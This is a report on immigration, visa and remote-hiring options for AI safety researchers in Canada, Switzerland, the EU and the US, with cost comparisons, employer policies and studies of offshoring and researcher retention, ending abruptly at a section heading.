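Canada has offered more to academics than to H-1B holders. A C$1.7 billion programme is meant to bring more than 1,000 foreign and expatriate researchers to the country. In May 2026, the Government of Canada's *Minister Joly announces major milestone with Phase 1 results of Canada's Talent* (2026) reported offers of 659 doctoral and postdoctoral awards to citizens of 72 countries. In August, the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat's *Government of Canada announces results for Intake 1 of the Eddie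 Goldenberg* (2026) announced 64 research chairs, worth an average of about C$7.9 million each over eight years, and money to recruit 63 early-career researchers.

Those numbers add up to 786 positions, but fewer than 786 researchers will move to Canada. The awards are only offers, universities have a year to fill the early-career posts, and the August results include dozens of Canadians who chose to stay. The examples in the announcement are from Arctic governance, medical imaging and transport, so the programme's effect on AI safety is unknown. Someone like Sana could benefit from a postdoctoral award, but she would need a university to host her.

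### Safety employers in Montreal and Toronto

Montreal has LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI systems that can make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. Bengio also founded Mila, an institute that brings together machine learning researchers, including some who work on safety, from several Quebec universities.

Most safety research in Toronto happens at the University of Toronto, where Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud have worked on alignment. The university's Schwartz Reisman Institute studies how to govern AI. The Vector Institute supports machine learning research across Ontario, and the language model company Cohere also has its headquarters in the city.

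Canada's government runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which also funds outside researchers through CIFAR, a research organization in Toronto. In June 2026, the Prime Minister's Office promised to expand the institute's work on evaluating AI models (*Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*). The government will also put C$350 million into Canadian AI institutions, including Vector, according to the Financial Express' *Canada unveils AI strategy targeting 250,000 jobs, stronger safeguards and $200 billion*. Most of that money could easily go to research unrelated to safety.

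Canadian permanent residence would also make Sana eligible for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which she could join remotely from Toronto.

### Switzerland

Citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can take a job in Switzerland without competing for a quota place. Lukas, who is German, would sign a contract, move to Zurich and register. With a contract of at least a year, he would get a five-year permit.

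Sana's employer must show the canton, the regional government, that it searched for a suitable candidate in Switzerland and the rest of the free movement area, that she is highly qualified, and that it will pay her the normal local salary. The canton and then the federal migration office must approve her. She also needs a place in the annual quota, which in 2026 was 8,500 permits for workers from outside Europe. British citizens, who lost free movement after Brexit, had a separate quota of 3,500.

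The search requirement is often a bigger obstacle than the quota, which employers have generally not used up in recent years. A laboratory could explain why it needs someone who has published on a particular kind of model evaluation, but it would have more trouble justifying a general software engineer, since the EU has thousands of them.

A Swiss doctorate would make this easier. Graduates of Swiss universities can stay for six months to look for work, and an employer can skip the candidate search if the job is of high scientific or economic interest. The graduate still needs a quota place. Doctoral students at Swiss universities are usually paid employees, so a newcomer choosing between a self-funded master's degree in London and a doctorate in Zurich should consider the later job search as well as the salary.

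Zurich has the most jobs. Google has a large research office there, and Anthropic and OpenAI have opened smaller ones, partly to hire people who cannot or will not move to California. Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich, a technical university, studies attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The main employer in Lausanne is EPFL, which worked with ETH on Apertus, an open language model released in 2025. The Simon Institute in Geneva works on international AI governance. ETH tightened its security checks on applicants in sensitive fields in 2024, so Sana should ask early whether her nationality and subject would delay an offer.

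Pakistani citizens can get permanent residence in Switzerland after ten years, or after five if they are well integrated and speak the local language. The rules for newcomers may also change more suddenly than in the EU, because Swiss voters can force a referendum on immigration. In 2014 they narrowly backed quotas on all immigrants, including EU citizens, although Parliament then passed a much weaker version.

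### Permits in the European Union

The Blue Card is the closest thing the EU has to a common work visa, and every member except Denmark and Ireland issues it. It is for graduates with a job contract of at least six months and a salary above a national threshold. A holder's partner can work, and after a year the holder can move to a job in another participating country through a simpler application. Germany issued about 69,000 of the 89,000 Blue Cards granted in 2023.

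The second common route is the researcher permit under Directive 2016/801. The researcher and a university or other research organization sign a hosting agreement that sets out the project, pay and working conditions. She does not have to meet the Blue Card salary threshold, and she can do part of the research in other member countries. When the project ends, she can stay for at least nine months to find a job or start a business. A safety nonprofit can host researchers if the national authorities recognize it as a research organization, but a new group may find it quicker to place them at a partner university.

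Whether a modest salary is enough depends on national rules. Suppose Sana has a job offer of €55,000 a year in each of three countries. The table uses the salary thresholds in force at the start of 2026, with Dutch monthly amounts converted to annual ones.

| Country and route | Minimum salary | Is €55,000 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Blue Card | €50,700 | Yes |
| Germany, Blue Card within three years of a degree | €45,934 | Yes |
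| France, Blue Card | €59,373 | No |
| Netherlands, highly skilled migrant under 30 | €52,284 | Yes |
| Netherlands, highly skilled migrant aged 30 or over | €71,304 | No |

In the Netherlands, Sana qualifies at 29, but her salary would be more than €16,000 too low if she applied after turning 30. The immigration service must also recognize her employer as a sponsor, and it aims to decide such applications in about two weeks. In France, she could avoid the Blue Card threshold with a "talent" permit for researchers, which is the French version of the hosting agreement and lasts up to four years.

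Germany has the fastest path to permanent residence. Blue Card holders can apply after 27 months with basic German, or after 21 months with intermediate German. A researcher on a hosting agreement normally has to wait three years, so Sana should ask for the Blue Card if she qualifies for both permits.

Safety employers in the EU are scattered. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute both do safety research in Tübingen, Germany. The nonprofits CeSIA and SaferAI are in Paris, and a group at Charles University in Prague studies how AI systems and people interact. The European AI Office in Brussels also hires for safety work, but normally only EU citizens. Few of these cities have more than a handful of safety employers, so a researcher who loses her job will often have to move again to stay in the field.

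### What the European recruitment funds have delivered

In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe, a €500 million package to attract scientists between 2025 and 2027. It raised the maximum extra funding for setting up a laboratory from €1 million to €2 million for winners of European Research Council grants who move to the EU. These grants mostly go to people who already have a strong record, and Sana would have to compete with applicants ten years ahead of her.

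Several countries added their own funds. France promised €100 million, the Netherlands set aside €25 million, and Germany started a programme to recruit 1,000 researchers. Far fewer researchers are recorded as having arrived. Aix-Marseille University received about 300 applications for a €15 million scheme aimed at researchers in the United States, and welcomed the first eight in June 2025. The Austrian Academy of Sciences recruited 25 researchers from the United States with grants of up to €500,000 each.

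The two schemes suggest that Europe at first recruited dozens of researchers, not thousands, though two are too few to judge the whole effort, and a professor can take a year or more to move a laboratory. Most of the money also goes through universities, so a safety nonprofit in Paris or Berlin can't use it to match a San Francisco salary.

### The same researcher in three places

Suppose companies in Toronto, Zurich and Berlin each offer Sana a job as a research engineer at a normal local salary. The waits are our estimates and include time for documents and security checks.

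| | Toronto | Zurich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Global Talent Stream | Permit for non-European workers | EU Blue Card |
| What the employer must show | The job fits the stream and pays the going wage | No suitable candidate in Switzerland or the free movement area | A qualifying contract and normal pay |
| Annual quota for the permit | No | Yes | No |
| Likely wait | 1 to 4 months | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 5 months |
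| Government charges at the start | C$240 for her, C$1,000 for the employer | A few hundred francs | About €175, plus €411 for faster processing |
| Can she change employers? | Only with a new permit | Usually, on a permit of a year or more | Yes, but she must report a change in the first year |
| Could a partner work? | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Earliest permanent residence | About 20 months, if she has enough points | 5 years, or 10 without good integration | 21 months, or 27 with only basic German |
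| Earliest citizenship application | About 4 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Moving to Canada, Switzerland or the European Union is cheap compared with moving to Britain, where a couple and their employer would pay more than £16,000 for five years. Switzerland's compulsory health insurance is a large and easily overlooked cost, at more than CHF 400 a month for an adult, although Zurich salaries usually more than cover it.

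How long Sana would wait to move to Berlin depends mostly on the German missions in Pakistan, where applicants can wait months for an appointment. Her employer can pay the €411 fee to have the authorities in Germany check the case first, after which the mission should offer an appointment within about three weeks. We think this is worth the fee in Sana's case.

We would choose Berlin if the three jobs were equally good. Toronto is easier for someone who speaks only English, and it has more safety researchers, but Sana's path to permanent residence there depends on a cut-off she can't predict, whereas in Germany she knows the conditions in advance. Zurich makes the most sense if the offer is from one of the large laboratories, which can handle the paperwork and would give her experience she could not get in the other two cities.

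The order would change for other people. A French speaker would have a much stronger case for Canada. Lukas can work in Berlin or Zurich without a work permit, but he would need one in Toronto.

### Permanent homes or waiting rooms

Most applicants for Canada's 2023 permit for H-1B holders seem to have been waiting in the United States and to have applied for the permit as insurance. The number of arrivals was about 16% of the 10,000 applications, though a larger share of those who got a permit may have moved, since the 10,000 counts applications rather than approvals. Andres Pelenur, a Toronto immigration lawyer, told Osman that people in the United States are very keen to stay and get their green cards. This differs slightly from the common description of Canada, Switzerland and EU countries as waiting rooms, where researchers stay until the United States lets them in.

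It's also easier to move to the United States from Canada than from Europe. Once Sana became a Canadian citizen, she could apply for TN status. Swiss or German citizenship gives no equivalent right to work there. In all three countries, large companies can also transfer some staff to a US office after a year abroad.

Surveys and tax records suggest that most immigrants stay, but highly educated people are the most likely to leave. The Institute for Canadian Citizenship estimated in 2025 that about one in five immigrants leaves Canada within 25 years, and that those with doctorates leave at a higher rate. In a large German survey published that year, about a quarter of immigrants had thought about leaving, but only about 3% had definite plans. None of these figures is specific to AI researchers, and many who leave go home or to a third country rather than to the United States.

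We therefore doubt that "waiting room" describes most people who move. The term fits single researchers at large companies better than people with families, and Canada better than Germany. US green card queues also make moving to the US less attractive, since Canadian citizenship would not shorten the wait for someone born in India.

A researcher who might leave later has reason to compare how long she can be away without losing permanent residence. In Canada she normally keeps it if she spends at least two years out of every five in the country, so Sana could try a job in San Francisco for up to three years and still return. A German settlement permit usually lapses after six months abroad unless the authorities approve a longer absence beforehand. If Sana expects an American offer, this difference is a good reason to prefer Toronto after all.

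## How employers sponsor, hire remotely or open offices abroad

An employer that wants to hire Meera or Sana can bring her to a hub, employ her where she lives, or open an office in a country that will admit her. Large companies can do all three, but a nonprofit with ten staff usually picks whichever it can arrange soonest.

### What job advertisements promise

Employers word their offers of sponsorship carefully because they can file a petition but cannot guarantee the result. Anthropic tells candidates that if it makes them an offer, "we will make every reasonable effort to get you a visa", and it retains an immigration lawyer to help. It uses the same wording for jobs in London and the United States. In an older version from around March 2025, Anthropic warned that operations roles were "especially difficult to support". Recent advertisements omit the warning, although many operations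 jobs still do not qualify for an H-1B.

As a research nonprofit, METR can file H-1B petitions outside the lottery. In an advertisement for a cloud engineering job in Berkeley, METR (2026) wrote, "we can likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa for this role". In a general notice first posted in 2023, METR gives non-technical staff only "a small chance" of sponsorship.

FAR.AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies and tests AI models, sponsors visas for in-person employees, according to its *Research Scientist* posting, and hires other people remotely in most countries. For MATS's *Research Manager*, a staff job in Berkeley or London, sponsorship is possible but not guaranteed, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's summary. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* page has a "Visa sponsorship" tag but no terms, so an applicant would have to ask which visa Redwood files for and whether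 all five of its open jobs qualify.

US law requires an H-1B employer to pay its own lawyer and the petition fees, and the employer may not pass these costs on to the researcher if that would bring her pay below the required wage. The employer must also pay the lawyer for any labour certification. No such rule covers the O-1A, so a small nonprofit could ask a researcher to pay for that petition.

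Job offers are usually conditional on work authorization, so an employer can withdraw one if the petition fails. It might instead file again with better evidence, try another visa category, or hire the person remotely. Before resigning from her current job, a candidate should ask which of these the employer would do and how long it would hold the new job for her. If an employer dismisses someone on an H-1B or O-1A before the approved period ends, it must offer to pay the reasonable cost of the trip home.

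Hiring directly from abroad became easier in autumn 2026, when USCIS began approving H-1B petitions filed without the $100,000 charge, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*. A federal judge in California had blocked the charge at the end of September, including under the renewed proclamation, and the government appealed. Some employers waited longer for a decision than the 15 business days they had paid for. Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* reports that USCIS will collect the charge if higher courts lift the orders blocking it.

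A candidate abroad who already holds a valid H-1B visa is a safer hire. USCIS guidance from October 2025 applied the $100,000 fee to people outside the United States who had no such visa, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. She may also be able to skip the consular interview, as well as the lottery if USCIS has already counted her against the annual limit.

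### Sharing the paperwork

A new organization can avoid much of this work by operating under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds its money and employs its staff. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, sponsored Epoch AI and Apollo Research, a London evaluation group, in their early years. A sponsor can use one lawyer and one payroll for several projects, and it usually keeps a percentage of each project's income. The visa options depend on the sponsor's status.

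A university can also use a nonprofit's grant to employ a researcher and file for an H-1B or J-1 itself. The nonprofit gives up some control, because the university may charge overheads, claim ownership of inventions and require a professor to supervise the researcher.

Some people have suggested that a single organization handle visas for the whole field. Employers could share its lawyer, template letters and experience of past cases, which would help small groups a good deal. But an H-1B petition has to come from the organization that will employ the researcher, so a central office could prepare the forms but could not sign most of them.

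### Hiring a contractor

Suppose a Berkeley research nonprofit wants Meera to start next month. The quickest way is to contract with her as a self-employed researcher in Bangalore. She sends a monthly invoice, and the nonprofit doesn't need to set up a company in India.

Because she does all the work in India, the nonprofit normally collects a form certifying that she is a foreign person and withholds no US tax. She pays Indian income tax herself. On a full-time research salary she would also have to register for India's goods and services tax, though the rate on exported services is zero. She gets no insurance, pension or paid leave unless she negotiates them.

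A contract with a researcher in India has to state who owns her research. A US employer normally owns what its staff write as part of their jobs, but a contractor usually keeps the copyright until she signs it over. Under Indian law, a copyright transfer that states no period lasts only five years, and one that names no territory covers only India. A nonprofit that reuses its California contract could therefore lose ownership of its evaluation software after five years.

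Access to models and data is mainly a security problem. FAR.AI's *Infrastructure Engineer* job listing includes issuing laptops, granting and removing permissions, and setting up new staff in other time zones and candidates on short trials. Open models pose little difficulty. If a nonprofit tests unreleased models for a company, their agreement may allow only the nonprofit's employees to access them.

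The main danger is that a contractor may legally be an employee. If Meera works 40 hours a week for one organization, under its manager and on its laptop, an Indian court could decide she is an employee. The nonprofit might then owe pension contributions, leave, severance and penalties dating back to her first day. A contract therefore suits a three-month project much better than a permanent job. A later version of *Research Scientist* offers people outside the United States and Singapore full-time work at FAR.AI either as contractors or through another company. Applicants should ask which it would be.

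### Using an employer of record

An employer of record is a company that legally employs a worker in her own country on behalf of a foreign organization that directs her work. The Berkeley nonprofit would pay the company Meera's salary, the employer's contributions and a fee, which is often around $600 a month. The company withholds her tax and provides the benefits that Indian law requires.

Ownership of Meera's research now has to pass to the employer of record and then to the nonprofit, and both contracts need to provide for this. Access can also be harder to arrange with an AI company because her employment contract is with another firm.

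The arrangement largely removes the risk of reclassification, but the nonprofit could still become taxable in India. Tax officials may decide that it has a "permanent establishment" (a taxable presence) if it has a fixed place of business there or someone who regularly agrees contracts for it. Meera would pose little risk by running experiments at home, while a colleague who negotiated agreements with Indian ministries would pose more. Guidance updated in November 2025 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests that hiring someone remotely only for their skills does not normally create a taxable presence, but India does not always follow OECD guidance. A US charity should also check whether its tax exemption applies abroad.

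Some countries restrict employer-of-record arrangements. Germany, for example, normally limits leasing a worker to the same client to 18 months. An employer of record is also a poor way to get someone a visa. British rules, for instance, bar a licensed sponsor from bringing in a worker to fill an ongoing routine job at another organization. Sana, a Pakistani citizen, could work through an employer of record in Lahore but could not use one to move to London. In Iran, US sanctions would rule out most such jobs.

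An employer of record can also employ someone who is waiting for a US visa. Someone abroad cannot start an H-1B job while the petition is pending. The law firm Meltzer Hellrung advises employers to consider overseas contracts or an employer of record in the meantime, according to Kessie's *US Courts Block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee As Visa Approvals Resume*. Meera could work from Bangalore until her visa arrived, and the nonprofit would not lose her if it never did.

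### Setting up a subsidiary

An organization that has its own company abroad can employ people there directly. FAR.AI did this in Singapore, where its staff work for a nonprofit company limited by guarantee. The company can run its own benefits plan, own the research under an agreement with its American parent, and treat staff as colleagues when granting access. It can also sponsor local work visas, which isn't possible under a contract or through most employers of record.

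An organization that opens a subsidiary abroad will be taxable in that country, or at least have to file accounts there. It needs a local payroll, an accountant and often a resident director, and must document transfers between itself and the subsidiary. If these cost $36,000 a year, a subsidiary becomes cheaper than an employer of record charging $7,200 a person once it has more than five staff. The most common problem is that a grant ends, the staff leave, and the charity pays accountants for another year to close the empty company.

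### The yearly cost of one researcher

FAR.AI advertised its research scientist job at $120,000 to $190,000, so the table uses the midpoint for Meera in both places. The employer in Berkeley is a research nonprofit that files an H-1B petition outside the lottery. The visa costs $4,000 in government fees, including fast processing, and $5,000 for a lawyer. The table spreads these costs and a $10,000 move over three years.

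| Yearly cost to the employer | Berkeley, H-1B | Bangalore, employer of record |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $155,000 | $155,000 |
| Payroll tax or social contributions | $11,900 | $13,000 |
| Health insurance and US pension match | $12,100 | $1,000 |
| Employer of record's fee | $0 | $7,200 |
| Visa fees and lawyer | $3,000 | $0 |
| Moving costs | $3,300 | $0 |
| Desk and meals | $12,000 | $2,400 |
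| Two trips to meet colleagues | $0 | $8,000 |
| Total | $197,300 | $186,600 |

We calculated the Indian contributions by assuming that half her salary counts as basic pay. Of that basic pay, 12% goes to her provident fund and 4.81% to the lump sum that Indian employers pay long-serving staff when they leave. An employer can often contribute much less to the fund. The insurance, desk and travel figures are our assumptions.

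If it pays Meera the same salary in either place, the nonprofit saves only $10,700, or about 5%, by keeping her in Bangalore. Employers that save a lot by hiring abroad do so by paying less, and FAR.AI's pay depends partly on location. If a court restored the $100,000 charge, the Berkeley job would cost another $33,300 a year over three years, far more than anything in the table except salary.

### Why a remote employee cannot work from Berkeley

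Meera can lawfully do this job from Bangalore because she has the right to work in India. If she flew to California as a visitor and did the same work at the nonprofit's office, she would probably be working illegally, even if she were still paid into an Indian bank account. Neither a US grant or contract nor an employer of record can authorize her to work in the United States.

A remote employee could visit for meetings, a conference or a planning retreat if she got a visitor visa. These limits can be awkward for employers. FAR.AI's remote *Technical Project Manager* job involves up to one trip a month, which would be hard for an Indian citizen still waiting for a visitor visa interview. FAR.AI offers to sponsor a US or Singapore visa for the job.

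Visa problems can arise before a researcher is hired. METR usually asks candidates to spend about two days on a trial in its office. According to METR's *Careers*, it pays for trials "subject to visa and other restrictions". An unpaid trial would not necessarily solve the problem, since useful unpaid work can still count as employment. A remote trial from the candidate's own country is simpler, although METR would learn less about working with the candidate in person.

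### Where companies and nonprofits have opened offices

Anthropic and OpenAI both opened London offices in 2023, and both employ safety researchers there. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London when it announced that the city would become its largest research base outside the United States, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Their work includes alignment and evaluation. OpenAI said it chose London for British talent and universities. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged in City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* that the company had hired from Google DeepMind. DeepMind employs about 2,000 people in the UK, so many potential recruits already live there.

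Anthropic had more than 200 staff in London in April 2026 and was taking space for about 800. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reports around 60 AI safety researchers, citing the company's regional head, Pip White. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) describes the same 60 as AI researchers, so fewer may work on safety. That article links the expansion mainly to demand from European businesses, while Quinn, in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*, quotes White saying the company wanted to be near British talent and institutions that take AI safety seriously. British officials had courted Anthropic after its dispute with the US government, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*.

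Most other offices are a poor guide to where safety jobs are. Anthropic (2026) opened in Milan, its sixth European city, mainly to work with Italian companies and developers. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic placed its sales growth in Dublin and London and described only Zurich as "research-focused", without saying how much of that research is on safety. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to hire 450 people in Ireland, but applied AI generally means building products for customers.

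OpenAI announced a Singapore office in 2024 to work with partners, governments and customers, according to The Star's *OpenAI starts hiring in Singapore for second Asia office* (2024). In May 2026 it added an applied laboratory that should bring its staff there to about 200, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Open First Applied AI Lab Outside US in Singapore* (2026). Anthropic opened a Singapore office in October and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave no staff numbers, so the agreement does not show that safety researchers work there.

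FAR.AI's Singapore office is the clearest case of a safety nonprofit expanding abroad. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) cites partnerships with two government agencies and a university as the reasons for opening it. One project with the government tests how persuasive chatbots are. The announcement does not mention visas, but FAR.AI's job listing *Senior Research Engineer* described the planned office as an "alternative location" to Berkeley. Meera could now apply to FAR.AI for an in-person job in Singapore without entering the H-1B lottery. She would need an Employment Pass, the country's main visa for professionals, which requires a minimum salary and usually a points test.

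We found no AI company or safety nonprofit that gave visas as its reason for opening an office. The local talent an organization wants to hire can include people who cannot move to California, but the announcements do not distinguish them from people who prefer to stay where they are.

### Transferring to the United States after a year

An employer can later transfer a researcher from an overseas office to the United States on an L-1 visa. The researcher must have worked abroad for a related company, such as a parent or subsidiary, for one continuous year in the past three years. The L-1 has no lottery, annual limit or prevailing wage requirement, and the $100,000 H-1B charge never applied to it. The researcher's spouse can work on arrival, unlike the spouses of most H-1B holders.

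If Anthropic hires Meera in London in February 2027, it could transfer her to San Francisco from February 2028, once she has worked abroad for a year. Days she spends in the United States on business trips do not count towards that year, so they would delay the transfer slightly. She could use the L-1B, which is for staff with specialized knowledge and lasts up to five years. Anthropic would have to show that she knows something particular to the company, such as how its internal testing system works. General skill in machine learning is not enough. Managers and executives can use the L-1A, which lasts up to seven years and can lead to a green card without a labour certification.

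Time as a contractor does not count towards the year of employment abroad that the L-1 requires, and time with an employer of record is risky because that company is not related to the American one. An employer that hopes to transfer someone should put her on its own subsidiary's payroll from the start. Nonprofits can use the L-1 too, but since they have no shareholders, they have to use other evidence, such as the makeup of their boards, to prove that the two organizations are under common control.

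Nationals of countries under a full US entry ban cannot get an L-1 visa, but Nigerians such as Tunde still can.

### What people lose by working elsewhere

Remote staff can lose benefits even when their salary is the same. FAR.AI pays 94% of health insurance premiums, matches pension contributions up to 2% of pay and gives 25 days of paid leave, but only for full-time employees in the United States, according to its *Research Engineer*. Staff abroad get whatever local law and their contract provide.

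Remote staff abroad also work less conventional hours. FAR.AI has asked remote staff to overlap with the Berkeley working day for two hours. If Berkeley starts at 9 am, its first two hours are 5 pm to 7 pm in London. In Bangalore they are 9:30 pm to 11:30 pm in summer and an hour later in winter. A researcher in Singapore would probably overlap with the end of the Berkeley afternoon instead, starting at around 6 am.

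METR seems to think distance harms the work itself. Its technical staff are in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, and for its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* role, METR strongly prefers candidates who will join them. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) offers some support. At a large American company, software engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received about a fifth more comments on their code than those with a distant teammate, and most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed for covid. Sitting together also made engineers, especially senior ones, write less code. Remote work therefore probably harms a newcomer like Meera more than an experienced researcher with a settled project.

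A small office has some of the same problems. Its staff can talk to each other, but decisions about which models to release and how to use computing power may still be made in California while they are asleep. It is also more exposed to sudden US restrictions. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, a San Francisco team could in principle have continued with its American members, but a London team of only British and European researchers would have had nobody left to do the work.

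Small groups in London also face local competition. Constantin (2026) reports in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that American AI companies are taking record amounts of office space and squeezing British startups. A safety nonprofit opening there would compete for office space and engineers in the same market, so a cheaper city with a good university may suit it better if the people it wants to hire can get visas there.

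## What the evidence shows about visas and where researchers work

Visa rules probably explain little about why AI safety employers are in the Bay Area and London, but much more about who gets to work for them. The United States has the most safety jobs despite having some of the hardest visas to get, so employers don't seem to settle wherever visas are easiest. There is good evidence on how visa limits affect large companies, weaker evidence on AI researchers, and almost none on AI safety.

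### What companies do when they lose a worker

Companies that apply for many visas may be growing quickly and expanding abroad anyway, so simply comparing them with other companies reveals little about the effect of visas. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon (2020) linked government visa records to confidential surveys of 2,263 US multinationals from 1994 to 2014, and used two methods to separate the effect of visas from that growth.

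Glennon's first method used the sudden cut in the annual H-1B limit from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She measured how many H-1B workers each company had sought in 2001, relative to its US staff, because the limit did not yet restrict hiring that year. After the cut, the companies that had relied most on the visa increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than companies that had sought no H-1B workers. Foreign employment had followed similar trends in both groups before the cut, so the heavy users were probably not just expanding faster. The effect came from the heaviest users, but it remained when she left out the top fifty.

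Her second method used the 2007 and 2008 lotteries, which randomly selected the petitions that went forward. A shortfall of H-1B workers equal to 1% of a company's US staff raised its foreign employment growth by 12% to 16%. That is about 0.42 jobs abroad for each H-1B job the company could not fill. (NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) gives 0.3, from an earlier version of the paper.) For companies already active in at least 15 countries, the figure was 0.93.

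On average, a company that loses five H-1B workers in the lottery hires about two people abroad in response. Glennon found no sign that companies hired more Americans instead, so the other three jobs disappear. Visa limits can therefore shrink a research team as well as move part of it abroad.

The new foreign jobs were concentrated in India, China and Canada. Most H-1B workers came from India and China, while Canada was close and let companies bring in skilled foreigners more easily. The effect was smaller in other countries. In countries where a company already had staff, the growth was entirely in research and development. Among the 25 countries where US multinationals were most active, companies that relied heavily on H-1B visas also became 5% more likely to open in a new country and 10% more likely to start research in one.

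The lottery results are the most convincing part of the study, but they are not a perfect experiment. Although the draw was random, companies chose how many applications to file, and some file more than they need. Glennon got similar results with and without an adjustment for this. Her figure could also be too low, because it leaves out jobs in countries that were new to the company.

Glennon's study covers only US companies with operations abroad, which Google resembles more than a ten-person Berkeley nonprofit does. The nonprofit may be exempt from the H-1B lottery, and if it does lose a hire, it has no foreign office where that person could work. Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants. The lotteries she studied also took place almost twenty years ago, when remote work was less common, so companies might now move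 more of the lost jobs abroad.

Among companies that use H-1B visas, the need to replace lost workers seems to have influenced offshoring more than the loss of immigrants' knowledge of their home countries. Immigrants often know the language, business customs and people there, so a company with fewer of them might expand abroad less. Glennon cites several studies that link immigration to more foreign investment. We found no later study that contradicts her offshoring result.

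Economists disagree more about the effect on American workers. Fragomen's *Report Finds Lack of H-1B Visas Causes Job and Wage Loss* (2014) summarizes a report by the Partnership for a New American Economy, a group that campaigned for immigration reform. Using the same two lotteries, the group concluded that visa denials reduced jobs and pay for US-born technology workers. Other economists, including Doran, Gelber and Isen, have found that foreign workers partly replace other staff or hold down wages. We can learn little from either result about where a company puts its laboratory.

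### Why the jobs are in the hubs

In 2018, after the H-1B limit had been binding for 14 years, US multinationals still spent 85% of their research money in the United States. Glennon gives several reasons for keeping research near headquarters: much of what researchers know is hard to pass on at a distance, a single large laboratory can be more efficient than several small ones, and companies want to protect their secrets.

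*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) attributes the concentration of AI talent partly to the higher salaries and better resources that large companies offer in rich countries. Each researcher who moves to a hub also makes it more attractive to the next. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it against visas the way Glennon tested the H-1B limit.

Europe is a rough comparison, but free movement there has not been enough to create a hub for AI safety research. EU citizens can take a job in any of the 27 member states without a visa, yet the EU's safety employers are few and scattered. London became a hub largely because Google DeepMind was already there, and it kept growing after Britain ended free movement for EU citizens. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their London offices more than two years after that change.

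The American hub depends on immigration. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2019. Only 31% of those working at US institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. US laboratories and universities attracted the others, who also needed the government's permission to enter.

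### Whether AI graduates stay

Around 90% of foreigners who finished an AI doctorate in the United States stayed in the short term, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years, according to *Majority of international AI PhDs want to work in the United States*. The study, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used career data for about 2,000 recent graduates. Its findings date from 2019, before the pandemic and the restrictions of 2025 and 2026.

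Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, followed people much longer. They matched people who earned US science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019 with their later publications, and inferred each person's country from the institutions listed on their papers. About 10% had left the US after five years and 25% after 15. In AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%.

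These rates include Americans, who make up more than half of the graduates and need no visa to stay. The 15-year rate was about half the foreign share of graduates, so if everyone who left was foreign, about half of the foreign graduates had left after 15 years. The true proportion is lower, because some Americans also moved abroad.

The study also counts only people who could be matched to at least five publications. A graduate who stayed in the country but joined a company and stopped publishing would drop out of the data, while one who left to become a professor in Hanoi would remain. That would make leaving look more common than it is. Someone who left for a company in Singapore could also drop out, which would have the opposite effect.

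The overall rate of leaving has been stable for decades, even though the H-1B limit tripled and then fell back. This suggests that the limit was not the main influence on whether scientists who kept publishing stayed, since many of them work at universities exempt from it. But Shvadron and colleagues point to earlier research in which immigration policy had a large effect on who stayed. Both could be true if, for example, green card delays drive out Indian and Chinese graduates but the effect is hidden in an average over all nationalities.

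To find out why people leave the United States, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed recent AI doctoral graduates of leading US universities for *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*. They received 254 replies between November 2019 and January 2020, 43 of them from people working abroad.

Explaining in their own words why they had left, half of the 43 mentioned family, 35% mentioned research opportunities abroad and 23% (about ten people) mentioned immigration. When asked directly about the US immigration system, 33% (about 14 people) called it extremely relevant to their decision. By our calculation, about 12 of the 43 were US citizens, who could have had immigration trouble only through a partner or relative. Excluding them, the share who found the system extremely relevant could be as high as 45%.

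Among non-citizens still in the United States, 60% reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12% of foreigners working in other countries. More than three-quarters of those with difficulties in the United States said these made them more likely to leave. All of them were still in the country when they replied, so the survey doesn't show how many later left because of these difficulties.

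Aiken and colleagues got replies from only 11% of the people they contacted. Academics were overrepresented, and graduates working in China were harder to reach, so the survey probably missed some of the people who had left.

Surveys of intentions are more useful when they ask about a definite plan. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* reports that 87% of foreigners who finished a US computer science doctorate in 2017 intended to stay, close to the roughly 90% of AI graduates who initially did. In March 2025, *Nature* asked a vaguer question of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, and about 75% said they were considering leaving, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. That shows discontent, but people can consider leaving without planning to, and the European schemes described earlier had recruited only dozens of people.

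### Leading Chinese researchers

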